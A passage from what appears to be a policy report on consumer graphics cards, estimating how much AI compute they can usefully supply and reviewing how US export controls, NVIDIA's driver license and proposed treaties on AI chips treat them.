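Other volunteer projects have had similar limits. Anderson (2019), in *BOINC*, describes the software behind about 30 scientific projects, which together had some 700,000 devices with 560,000 GPUs. He cites studies in which 5% to 10% of people who learn about volunteer computing take part, and concludes that it could supply hundreds of exaFLOPS. The projects averaged 0.093 exaFLOPS. Most PC owners have never heard of them, so the participation rate among those who have is a poor guide to the whole population. This does not seem to improve with time. *Quantifying online citizen science* reports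 that SETI@home, which searched for signals from other civilizations, gained over a million accounts in its first six months but grew more slowly after that. Volunteer computing as a whole now has almost no growth.

Paying GPU owners attracts more hardware. Ethereum miners ran about 20 million GPUs in 2022. Basu (2026) estimates in *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work* that a newer currency, Pearl, drew the equivalent of 320,000 RTX 3090s within months of its launch.

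| Network | GPUs | Share of consumer GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Node0, AI training (2025) | over 1,700 | 0.0005% |
| Folding@home, three-day count (2020) | 280,000 | just under 0.1% |
| BOINC projects (2018) | 560,000 | up to 0.2% |
| Pearl mining (2026) | 320,000 RTX 3090 equivalents | 0.2% of total speed |
| Ethereum mining (2022) | 20 million | about 6% |

The GPU counts are measured or estimated from measurements, while the shares also depend on rough estimates of the stock at the time. Participation varies by a factor of about 12,000 between the smallest network and the largest. The other four fractions are all much less uncertain.

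### Hours, utilization and lost work

The best figures on hours come from software that logged volunteers' PCs. *The Computational and Storage Potential of Volunteer Computing*, which dates from 2006, reports that the program was running 81% of the time on average. During that time the PC was connected to a network 83% of the time, and its settings allowed computing 84% of the time. If these are independent, a PC was available for a job that needs a connection for:

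0.81 × 0.83 × 0.84 = 56% of the time.

Anderson's figure for desktops is about 60%. These numbers are old and come from people who had chosen to lend their PCs and often left them on for that purpose. An ordinary gaming PC that is on for five hours a day is available at most 21% of the time, and its owner is using the card for much of that.

Utilization can be high when consumer cards sit in proper servers with fast links. Luo and colleagues, who trained the Puro-2B models, report about 73% utilization with 24 RTX 5090s, or 238 trillion operations per second per card. With 96 cards, the speed per card fell to 192 trillion, or 59%, because the cards spent more of each step exchanging gradients. Both percentages are measured against a peak of 327 trillion, which blends the card's 8-bit and 16-bit speeds in proportion to their use. Measured against the 16-bit peak alone, the 24-card result would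 be 114%, which is impossible.

The Pluralis-8B run, conducted over the internet, reached roughly a fifth of peak speed, including communication losses. For a single card fine-tuning a model by itself, 40% of peak is a reasonable assumption.

Running a model for one person uses very little of a card's arithmetic speed. In the earlier example, a 32-billion-parameter model on an RTX 5090 could generate at most 82 tokens per second, which uses about 0.6% of the card's 8-bit peak. An H100 serving 27 users reached only about 4% of its peak, so a fair comparison has to discount both cards' peak speeds for low utilization.

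The last fraction depends on whether anyone has to check the work. Strangers' computers can return wrong answers because of faulty hardware or cheating, so BOINC projects often give each job to two machines and compare the results. According to Anderson, this at least halves capacity, but a system loses very little if it only occasionally checks machines that have proved reliable. AI training has a similar problem. In a typical round of the Covenant-72B run, only about 69% of the active machines had their updates counted, though some of the others were deliberate spares.

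GPUs in data centers are available much more of the time than those in home PCs. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025), a study of A100 and H100 failures, finds that every GPU node (a server with several GPUs) was available about 99% of the time. Failed nodes returned to service in an average of 0.3 hours, whereas the owner of a home PC that fails overnight may not notice until the next evening.

### What rental marketplaces show

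Several websites let owners rent out GPUs by the hour. Basu's data on one of the largest, vast.ai, are more useful than the companies' own claims about how many cards they can offer. The site had about 2,000 machines in the budget tier, which covers cards such as the RTX 3060 and RTX 3070. Even if each machine held eight cards, the total would be about 16,000 GPUs, a tiny part of the consumer stock. It also isn't clear how many are in homes rather than small server rooms.

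Before the Pearl mining software came out in May 2026, customers were renting about 57% of this tier. Afterwards they rented 94%, and prices rose 38% on average. Data-center GPU prices rose about 15% over the same period, so Basu attributes 23 percentage points of the increase to mining. That assumes prices for the two groups would otherwise have risen at the same rate, which is plausible but hard to prove. After the surge, very little spare supply was available at prices only slightly higher than before.

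Low earnings help explain why so few gamers rent out their cards. An RTX 3090 rented for about $0.15 an hour before the surge and was busy 60% of the time. At 350 watts and 17 cents per kilowatt-hour (kWh), roughly a US household rate, its electricity cost 6 cents an hour. The owner kept about $1.30 a day, before the site's fee and wear on the card. An RTX 3070 at $0.05 an hour earned barely enough to cover its electricity.

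The next table shows the prices offered on May 31, 2026. The last two columns give the median price divided by each chip's speed relative to an H100, first for 8-bit arithmetic and then for 16-bit training with 32-bit sums.

| Chip | Lowest price per hour | Median price per hour | Median per H100, 8-bit | Median per H100, training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 | $0.16 | $0.34 | $2.36 | $4.72 |
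| RTX 4090 | $0.40 | $0.94 | $2.82 | $5.63 |
| RTX 5090 | $0.30 | $1.20 | $2.83 | $5.66 |
| A100 | $0.67 | $1.14 | $3.62 | $3.61 |
| H100 | $1.47 | $4.18 | $4.18 | $4.18 |

At median prices, gaming cards are about a third cheaper than an H100 for 8-bit work but more expensive for training, even before accounting for their slow links and small memory. The comparison is rough because it covers one day, only ten H100 offers, and only unrented machines, which are probably the more expensive ones. Basu also lists exactly 64 offers for each of the three gaming cards, which looks like the limit of a search page, so the count is a poor measure of supply.

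Luo and colleagues' training cost of under $6,900 assumes $0.31 per card-hour, which is the cost of owning and powering the servers, spread over five years. The same 22,514 card-hours would cost about $27,000 at the median rental price.

No one seems to have independently measured how often rented consumer machines fail during a job, so estimates of these marketplaces' reliability are guesses.

### Energy and the limits of a home

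The main Puro-2B run can also be used as a fixed job for comparing energy use. It took about 1.7 × 10²² operations, 72% of them in 8 bits and the rest in 16. The table assumes that every chip runs at 62% of its peak speed, the average for the RTX 5090s, and draws its full rated power. The A100 has no 8-bit floating-point mode, so it does all the operations in 16 bits.

| Chip | Rated power (watts) | 16-bit operations per joule at peak (billions) | Hours on one chip | Electricity (kWh) | Cost at 17 cents per kWh |
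|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | 575 | 364 | 22,500 | 12,900 | $2,200 |
| A100 | 400 | 780 | 23,600 | 9,400 | $1,600 |
| RTX PRO 6000 | 600 | 840 | 9,400 | 5,600 | $960 |
| H200 | 700 | 1,414 | 4,800 | 3,300 | $570 |

The RTX 5090 needs nearly four times as much energy as the H200 for the same computation. The half-speed limit on 32-bit sums in GeForce cards accounts for a factor of more than two, since the RTX PRO 6000 has the same chip design without the limit and uses less than half the RTX 5090's energy. The gap may be smaller in practice, because a card whose Tensor cores run at half speed probably draws less than its rated power.

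Comparing whole systems gives a similar result. Pilz and colleagues put xAI's Colossus at 2.0 × 10²⁰ 16-bit operations per second on about 300 megawatts in March 2025, or 670 billion operations per joule, including cooling and other overhead. A home PC with an RTX 5090 that draws 800 watts from the wall performs about 260 billion operations per joule. The efficiency of leading AI supercomputers has grown by a factor of 1.34 a year, so a new site in late 2026 is probably about four times as efficient as the PC.

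The gap is even wider for inference. At the ceilings from the earlier example, an RTX 5090 serving one user uses nearly twelve times as much energy per token as an H100 serving 27 users.

Anderson argues in favor of home computing that data centers use energy to remove heat, while homes usually don't. Makin and Maliakkal (2025), in *Sustainable AI Training via Hardware–Software Co-Design*, cite a typical overhead of 10% to 60%, which would raise the H200's 3,300 kWh to at most 5,300 kWh. In a cold climate, a PC's heat also replaces some heating, so Anderson argues that the net energy use may be zero. That holds for a home with electric radiators in winter. A heat pump would deliver the same warmth with much less electricity, and in summer the heat is a nuisance or adds to the air-conditioning bill.

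Electricity costs little for small jobs but much more for continuous work. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens takes an RTX 4090 about two hours, and the whole PC uses around 1.3 kWh, or 22 cents of electricity. An 800-watt PC running continuously uses about 580 kWh a month, which costs roughly $100. Its power draw is two-thirds of an average household's, based on Pilz and colleagues' comparison of 300 megawatts with 250,000 households.

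The wiring limits how many cards a home can run. A standard US circuit supplies 15 amps at 120 volts, and electricians allow 80% of that for continuous loads, or 1,440 watts, so it can run only one such PC. All the power the PC draws becomes heat, about half as much as a typical space heater gives off, and its fans may run all night in a bedroom. Owners can reduce the power use, heat and noise by capping the card's power. Makin and Maliakkal cite a test at a supercomputing center in which a 90% cap saved 12% to 15% of the energy and made training take only 3% longer. Electricity and heat therefore rarely stop an owner from using a card for an evening, but they are good reasons not to lend it to strangers around the clock.

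### The usable total by task

The table multiplies the five fractions for four cases. Figures marked "judged" are based mainly on judgement, and the others at least partly on measurements or calculations from known hardware.

| | Frontier training, volunteers | Frontier training, paid | Fine-tuning at home | Inference at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installed speed (H100e) | 11.5 million | 11.5 million | 11.5 million | 23 million |
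| Memory | 30% (judged) | 30% (judged) | 87% | 87% |
| Participation | 0.1% | 6% | 1% (judged) | 5% (judged) |
| Hours | 56% | 90% (judged) | 25% (judged) | 10% (judged) |
| Utilization | 20% | 20% | 40% (judged) | 0.6% |
| Work kept | 70% | 70% | 95% (judged) | 99% (judged) |
| Usable speed (H100e at peak) | 270 | 26,000 | 9,500 | 600 |
| Data-center H100s doing the same work | 700 | 65,000 | 24,000 | 15,000 |

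Data-center chips don't reach their peak speed either, so the bottom row assumes that an H100 runs at 40% of peak in training and fine-tuning and at 4% in inference.

Participation reduces the usable total more than any other factor in the volunteer case, where it divides the total by 1,000, while utilization divides it by five and hours by less than two. It is also the largest discount for paid training and fine-tuning. For inference, utilization is the smallest number in the column, but most of that loss also occurs on an H100, so participation again reduces the equivalent number of data-center chips the most.

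The fractions are not fully independent, because enthusiasts are more likely both to volunteer and to own a large card. If all 280,000 GPUs in a network like Folding@home had 16 GB or more, the volunteer total would be about 2,000 H100e instead of 270. However, the two frontier columns leave out the extra compute that training seems to need as the number of participants grows, so the paid total in particular is probably too high. Even 65,000 working H100s would be only about a third of the 200,000 chips in Colossus, the leading site in early 2025.

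Nobody has counted how many people fine-tune or run models at home, so the last two columns are illustrations. At participation rates of 0.1% to 5%, home fine-tuning would be equivalent to 2,400 to 120,000 data-center H100s. The inference column also compares cards on a 32-billion-parameter model that doesn't fit on most of them. On the smaller models that fit, an H100 could serve more users at once, so the figure of 15,000 may be too high.

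Home inference could spread quickly, though, because each owner can decide alone and needs no network. If everyone with an 8 GB card ran a model for two or three hours a day, the total would match about 300,000 data-center H100s. If those cards ran agents 56% of the time, the total would match 1.7 million, about as many H100 equivalents as OpenAI had access to at the end of 2025.

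## Which rules cover or exempt consumer cards, and why

People who buy a graphics card and use it at home face almost no rules written for AI. US export controls apply when a card leaves the country or changes hands abroad. The RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 are the only gaming cards fast enough to need a license or an exception. Together with workstation cards of similar speed, they make up a little over 1% of the world's consumer and workstation GPUs and about 7% of their combined speed. The main proposals for international agreements on AI chips would also leave ordinary gaming PCs alone, though for different reasons.

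### The US export test

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, keeps the list of products that need an export license. Category 3A090 on that list covers AI chips. Whether a chip falls into it depends on the chip's total processing performance (TPP) and on whether its maker "designed or marketed" it for data centers.

A data-center chip falls in the strictest class, 3A090.a, if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density (TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters) is at least 5.92. The density test covers small, efficient chips that a buyer could use in large numbers. A less strict class, 3A090.b, covers some data-center chips that don't meet these thresholds.

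For all other chips, only the 4,800 threshold matters. A gaming card below it is outside 3A090, whatever its performance density. A card at or above it falls under 3A090.a, but the exporter may be able to use a license exception instead of applying for a license. BIS (2023) created the first such exception, Notified Advanced Computing. An exporter who wants to sell to China or another country under a US arms embargo notifies BIS 25 days in advance, and BIS can then allow the sale or require a license application. A second exception, added in 2024, covers other restricted countries and requires no notice.

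The table applies the test to four gaming cards and two data-center products.

| Product | Sold for | TPP | Performance density | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L4 | Data centers | 1,940 | 6.6 | Strictest class, no exception |
| RTX 5070 | Gaming | 1,975 | 7.5 | Outside 3A090 |
| RTX 5080 | Gaming | 3,602 | 9.5 | Outside 3A090 |
| RTX 4090 | Gaming | 5,285 | 8.7 | Strictest class, exception possible |
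| RTX 5090 | Gaming | 6,704 | 8.9 | Strictest class, exception possible |
| H100 | Data centers | 15,832 | 19.4 | Strictest class, no exception |

The L4 and the RTX 5070 have nearly the same total processing performance, but only the L4 needs an export license. The RTX 5070 would need one too if NVIDIA sold it as a server card.

NVIDIA has designed cards for China to fit just under the limit. The RTX 4090 D has 14,592 cores instead of the RTX 4090's 16,384, which gives it a TPP of about 4,707. The first RTX 5090 D kept all the cores of the RTX 5090, but NVIDIA cut its advertised AI speed from 3,352 to 2,375 trillion operations per second. The advertised figure is doubled to account for skipped zeros, so halving it and multiplying by 4 bits gives a TPP of 4,750. These designs suggest that NVIDIA didn't expect to sell the faster cards freely under the exception. *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem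 for US Export Controls?*, a 2024 study by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, likewise describes Chinese buyers' access to high-end gaming cards as partial.

Total processing performance (TPP) doesn't account for memory capacity or bandwidth, and the RTX 5090 D launched with the same 32 GB of memory and the same bandwidth as the RTX 5090. Bandwidth largely determines how fast a card runs a model for one user, so the 5090 D's lower TPP slows training much more than it slows private use of a chatbot.

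### What changed in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a license to export the most strictly controlled class of chips to almost any country. The rule also changed both gaming-card exceptions, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and BIS formally removed most of it on November 19, 2026.

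According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the November rule restores the earlier license requirements for specified groups of countries and adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except for sales to qualifying US-owned companies there. It also abolishes several license exceptions. The two exceptions that matter for gaming cards predate the Diffusion Rule, so they probably survive, but it is less certain how they apply in the five added countries.

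Whether a card needs an export license can depend as much on the buyer's nationality as on the destination. *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) explains that selling a covered chip anywhere outside the United States to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China requires a license, unless an exception applies. The rule therefore covers an RTX 5090 shipped to a Chinese company's office in Germany, but not an RTX 5080.

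The January 2026 licensing policy is less generous to gaming cards than it looks. It replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some exports to China and Macau. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* describes the eligible chips as NVIDIA's H200, its equivalents and less advanced chips. *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (Flanagan, Strosnider and colleagues, 2026) gives the limits as a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB per second. The RTX 5090 is well within both, with a TPP of 6,704 and bandwidth of 1,792 GB per second.

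The conditions, however, suit large sales of data-center hardware. An applicant must have an independent US laboratory test the product and show that the buyer screens remote users. The total TPP of a chip's exports to China and Macau may not exceed half of the TPP that the exporter has shipped to US customers. The policy also applies only to exports from the United States, but manufacturers assemble most graphics cards in Asia. An exporter of gaming cards would normally prefer the older exceptions.

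The policy probably affects gaming cards more by making a better product available. An H200 can do almost five times as much 16-bit training arithmetic as an RTX 5090 and has 141 GB of memory, so a Chinese company that can buy H200s has little reason to fill a data center with gaming cards. But Flanagan and colleagues report that the Chinese government told several companies it would approve H200 imports only in cases such as academic research, so Chinese policy may now be the obstacle.

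The November 2026 rule also covers rented computing. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, BIS had held since 2009 that cloud computing was not an export. BIS (2026) presents the new rule as bringing remote access into line with the controls on shipping hardware. Exporters now need a license when they know that 3A090 chips will go to a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or owned by Chinese parent companies. That threshold equals about 758 H100s or 1,790 RTX 5090s. RTX 5080s are outside 3A090, so a data center could apparently install any number of them without triggering this requirement.

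A separate rule from January 2025 requires chip factories to presume that an advanced logic chip is in the strictest class and meant for data centers, unless its designer is on an approved list or other evidence rebuts the presumption. Morrison Foerster reports that the November rule leaves fewer ways to rebut it. The presumption should have little effect on established makers of gaming cards, but an unapproved company that wants to make a gaming chip may first have to prove that the chip isn't an AI chip.

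The Chip Security Act, a bill that senators introduced in May 2025, would require exported chips to have a way of verifying their location. Its original text used the export categories to define which products it covered, so it would have applied to the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 as well as the H100. Exempting gaming products would take separate wording.

None of these measures requires Americans to register a card. The closest thing to registration is a policy at the US retailer Micro Center. Morales (2026), in *Micro Center requires photo ID and signed no-export pledge*, reports that the store makes RTX 5090 buyers show identification, disclose where they will install the card and promise to keep it in the country. TweakTown's *Micro Center starts asking RTX 5090 buyers for ID* (2026) says that the policy follows federal guidance on preventing diversion but does not appear to be a federal requirement.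 An export rule can therefore lead to checks on domestic buyers even though it does not cover domestic sales.

### NVIDIA's ban on data-center use

NVIDIA also restricts its gaming cards by contract. The license for its consumer drivers, the software a computer needs to use the cards, prohibits data-center use. When NVIDIA introduced this term in late 2017, it made an exception for blockchain processing, so under the license a data center could use gaming cards to mine cryptocurrency but not to train neural networks.

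The ban helps protect sales of more expensive data-center GPUs, and it works best on companies that need NVIDIA's support and can't risk a legal dispute. Aarne and Petrie say that major companies don't take advantage of cheap consumer GPUs for legal and practical reasons. A small company with one rack of cards has less to fear, and a foreign court may have little interest in enforcing the license. IAPS recommends that GPU makers go further and refuse warranties, support and software updates to buyers in countries of concern they suspect of using gaming cards in data centers.

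### How the stockpiling forecast has held up

The strongest case for worrying about exports of gaming cards is that a well-funded buyer could collect enough of them to replace data-center chips. IAPS simulated this for Chinese buyers up to 2035, and also reviewed the technical literature and interviewed experts on distributed computing. It compared three scenarios:

- In the baseline, the buyers import cards legally and avoid buying so many that the United States tightens its controls.
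- In the massive-investment scenario, they spend heavily and keep broad access to the market. IAPS considers this implausible, because BIS would react, and treats it as an upper limit.
- In the improved-enforcement scenario, legal access shrinks and the buyers depend partly on illegal trade.

A well-funded effort could collect hundreds of thousands or even millions of cards over ten years. Better policy and enforcement would cut that number by roughly a factor of three. The cards would be enough to reproduce GPT-4 quickly but not to keep up with the best models. IAPS expected the stockpile to provide at most about a fifth as much computing power as AI chips made in China.

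IAPS found that gaming cards offered three to six times as much theoretical performance per dollar as data-center GPUs. Launch-era prices support that range. At about $1,600 for an RTX 4090 and $27,500 for an H100, the gaming card offers 5.7 times as much 8-bit speed per dollar and 2.9 times as much 16-bit training speed. But the rental prices Basu collected, which also reflect electricity, servers and demand, show a much smaller advantage for 8-bit work and none for training.

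IAPS also estimated that data-center GPUs would train large models about three times as fast as gaming cards in 2025, and about five times as fast by 2035. An H100's peak 8-bit speed is three times that of an RTX 4090. But the best data-center GPU of 2025, the B300, already had 5.4 times the peak 8-bit speed of the best gaming card, the RTX 5090, and 10.7 times its peak speed in 16-bit training arithmetic. IAPS estimated training performance rather than peak speed, but the B300's better links and larger memory would widen the gap in practice. IAPS was right that the gap would grow, but it seems to have badly underestimated how fast.

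The judgment about model training has held up better. A stockpile of consumer cards could produce a useful model, but one well behind the frontier. Training GPT-4 took an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A data center with 100,000 RTX 4090s running at 40% of their training peak could do that much computation in about five weeks, but would need nearly two and a half years to match the training of Grok 4.

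There is no public count of gaming cards in Chinese data centers, so the forecast of the stockpile's size is hard to check. For a rough comparison, about 10% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to China, which would be around 4.3 million H100e by September 2026. A million RTX 5090s would add another 0.4 million H100e. This fits IAPS's view that gaming cards are a supplement, although the 4.3 million includes imported chips.

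IAPS thought that demand for gaming cards would depend mainly on the alternatives: Chinese chips, smuggled chips and foreign cloud services. The two US policy changes of 2026 have opposite effects on this demand. Licenses for the H200 make gaming cards less attractive, while limits on remote access remove foreign cloud services as an alternative.

The study first recommended keeping the distinction between data-center and consumer chips for now. A purely technical definition would be better in principle, but IAPS knew of none that chipmakers couldn't design around. IAPS also recommended that BIS deny the exception to buyers on its restricted lists and to any future gaming card that is highly suitable for large AI jobs. BIS has kept the distinction. The cards for China with a TPP just under 4,800 support IAPS's concern about relying on a numerical threshold alone.

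### A technical line: limits on networking

Regulators could exempt chips that are physically unable to work together in large numbers. BIS asked for such ideas when it issued its 2023 rule, and Gabriel Kulp, Daniel Gonzales and colleagues at the research organization RAND responded in 2024 with a working paper, *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*. It proposes a "fixed set" mechanism that would let a chip exchange data at full speed only with a small group of chips chosen in advance, and slowly with any others. The owner could still run models or do modest training, but couldn't combine thousands of exempt chips into a supercomputer. A second mechanism would make a chip stop working unless its owner regularly renewed a license.

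Gaming cards have already moved toward limited networking. The RTX 3090 had an NVLink connector, which the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 lack. But cards without the connector can still be clustered, as the Puro-2B project did with 96 RTX 5090s. To prevent such a cluster, a networking limit would also have to cover the PCI Express slot. Games load their images and textures through that slot, so the card would have to distinguish traffic for a game from traffic for another GPU.

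Better software also weakens any limit on bandwidth. With methods such as DiLoCo and SparseLoCo, machines exchange far less data during training, so a limit that would have stopped a training run in 2022 might only slow it today. The "fixed set" would still make large clusters less efficient, so it could be a reasonable condition for exempting new chips. But a regulator would have to keep revising the permitted bandwidth.

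### An exemption with conditions

Aarne and Petrie propose a different kind of control, "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", which would put a tamper-resistant processor next to each AI chip. The processor could prove to an inspector how the owner had used the chip, or block forbidden uses. Countries that agreed on such a system would have to decide which chips need it.

Aarne and Petrie think the countries could probably exempt consumer GPUs if there were reasonable efforts to make the cards less useful for large-scale computing and measures to stop any one buyer from stockpiling them. Inspectors and intelligence agencies would probably notice a government or large company using gaming cards on a large scale. Authorities could also ask distributors to document that a random sample of cards had gone to ordinary consumers.

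They add that there are probably too few consumer cards for a decisive stockpile, and that a buyer's purchases would become more visible as its share grew. The installed stock supports this. Matching the 1.74 million H100e that OpenAI had access to at the end of 2025 would take about 4.1 million RTX 5090s, close to the estimated 4.4 million cards worldwide, across all models, in the top speed class.

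For everyone else, the proposal is a small tax on chips that can run any software or have fast networking. Most buyers could then choose cheaper, more restricted products, as console owners do now. This is less convincing for gaming PCs, which people buy partly because they can run any software.

### A limit on clusters

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would ban the largest training runs. It was published by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from advanced AI. The treaty would require owners to keep any cluster above 16 H100 equivalents (H100e) in a declared and monitored facility, regardless of what its chips are for.

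A cluster would count if it exceeded a total TPP of 253,184 or a total memory of 1,280 GB. Chips would form a cluster if they were in the same place, had links between machines of more than 25 Gbit/s in total, or worked together on a job over any network. Hardware designed for other purposes would count if its owner could use it for AI. The next table shows how many cards of one model would exceed each limit.

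| Card | Memory (GB) | Cards to exceed the speed limit | Cards to exceed the memory limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4060 | 8 | 262 | 161 |
| RTX 3090 | 24 | 112 | 54 |
| RTX 4090 | 24 | 48 | 54 |
| RTX 5090 | 32 | 38 | 41 |
| RTX PRO 6000 (workstation) | 96 | 32 | 14 |

A gaming PC with one RTX 5090 reaches less than 3% of either limit. Crossing the speed limit would take 38 of these cards. They would draw about 22 kilowatts, as much as 15 standard US household circuits can supply continuously, so no ordinary gamer would cross it by accident. But a warehouse with 200 RTX 3070s left over from mining would exceed the memory limit, as would a very large internet café.

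The draft would also require approval for training runs above 10²² FLOP and ban those above 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take about a week to reach the first threshold and two years to reach the second. A single RTX 5090 training in 16-bit precision at 40% of its peak throughput would take almost four years to reach the first. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens uses about a twenty-thousandth of the 10²² FLOP threshold.

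Some existing projects would exceed both the cluster limit and the approval threshold. The Pluralis-8B network had a peak speed equal to that of 41 H100s and used 2.6 × 10²² FLOP. The slow internet connections between its members would not exempt it, because they worked together on one job. The main Puro-2B run used 1.7 × 10²² FLOP, and its 96 RTX 5090s have two and a half times the permitted speed. The draft would therefore cover the groups that have trained models on gaming cards, but not individual owners.

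Enforcement would be hardest near the limit. Scher and colleagues think authorities could easily find sites with 10,000 or more chips, but that finding clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. They propose that countries make reasonable efforts to monitor sales of more than one H100e, which no single gaming card reaches. They also say the cluster limit might have to fall to 8 H100e, or 19 RTX 5090s.

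### The case for leaving gaming PCs alone, and the replies

The biggest obstacle to regulating consumer cards is that about 350 million are already in use and nobody knows where most of them are. Aarne and Petrie consider a recall impractical. They conclude that restricting new cards would do little to stop malicious users, who could keep using old ones, and that the benefit would probably not justify the harm to trade and to people's access to computing.

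This argument is stronger for individual misuse than for total capacity. Cards sold since the start of 2023 supply about three-quarters of the combined speed of all desktop cards. If every new card had some form of control, controlled cards would supply most of that speed within about four years, even though tens of millions of old cards would still work. That might matter to a government worried about very large volunteer networks, but hardly to one worried about a single person with a harmful model, who needs only one old card.

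Privacy is a reason not to monitor consumer computers, even where monitoring is possible. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor them, and write that it would certainly not be "morally desirable" to do so, although they propose inspecting data centers, interviewing researchers and restricting what researchers publish. Checking sales is arguably much less intrusive than watching what people compute, but it can still involve personal information. Micro Center's form, for example, asks where the buyer will install the card.

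The best argument against exempting consumer cards is that small actors could misuse them. Aarne and Petrie accept that malicious users could still fine-tune and run models on consumer GPUs. They reply that such users would be unlikely to obtain the weights of powerful models if hardware guarantees protected the data centers where companies develop and run them. That reply doesn't apply to models whose developers publish the weights, so the safety of the exemption depends on the most dangerous open model that a consumer card can run. Open models that fit on one gaming card probably trail the best models by two years at most.

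Small models also keep improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a limit of 16 H100e would have to drop to about one RTX 5090 after 3.3 years to give the same protection. This is a large part of their case for restricting AI research as well as hardware, because they expect consumer computers to become dangerous eventually if research is not restricted.

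Aarne and Petrie consider the same trend less threatening because better methods also help those with the most computing power. Developers with large data centers would stay ahead and could use their stronger models to find and block attacks. Scher and colleagues answer that attack may be much easier than defense for some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, and that defenses that would eventually work may still arrive too late. Against such threats, being ahead offers limited protection, and what a small model can do matters more than how far it trails the frontier. Aarne and Petrie's view fits software vulnerabilities better, since a defender with a stronger model can often find and fix them first.

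The last dispute is whether gaming and data-center products will stay different enough for a rule to separate them. GeForce cards still have less memory, lack NVLink and run training arithmetic at half speed, and NVIDIA has a strong commercial reason to keep the two lines apart. IAPS warned that this incentive could weaken if gaming cards became the only products US companies could sell in China. The H200 policy makes that less likely, as long as China accepts the chips.

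Workstation cards are harder to classify than gaming cards. The RTX PRO 6000 has 96 GB of memory and runs training arithmetic at full speed, and NVIDIA sells it in both a workstation and a server edition. Under the US test, whether an exporter may use an exception for the card can depend on how it is marketed. Under the cluster limit, 14 cards of either edition would need monitoring. Speed and memory are better criteria than marketing for such a card, and using them would affect almost no one who bought a PC to play games.
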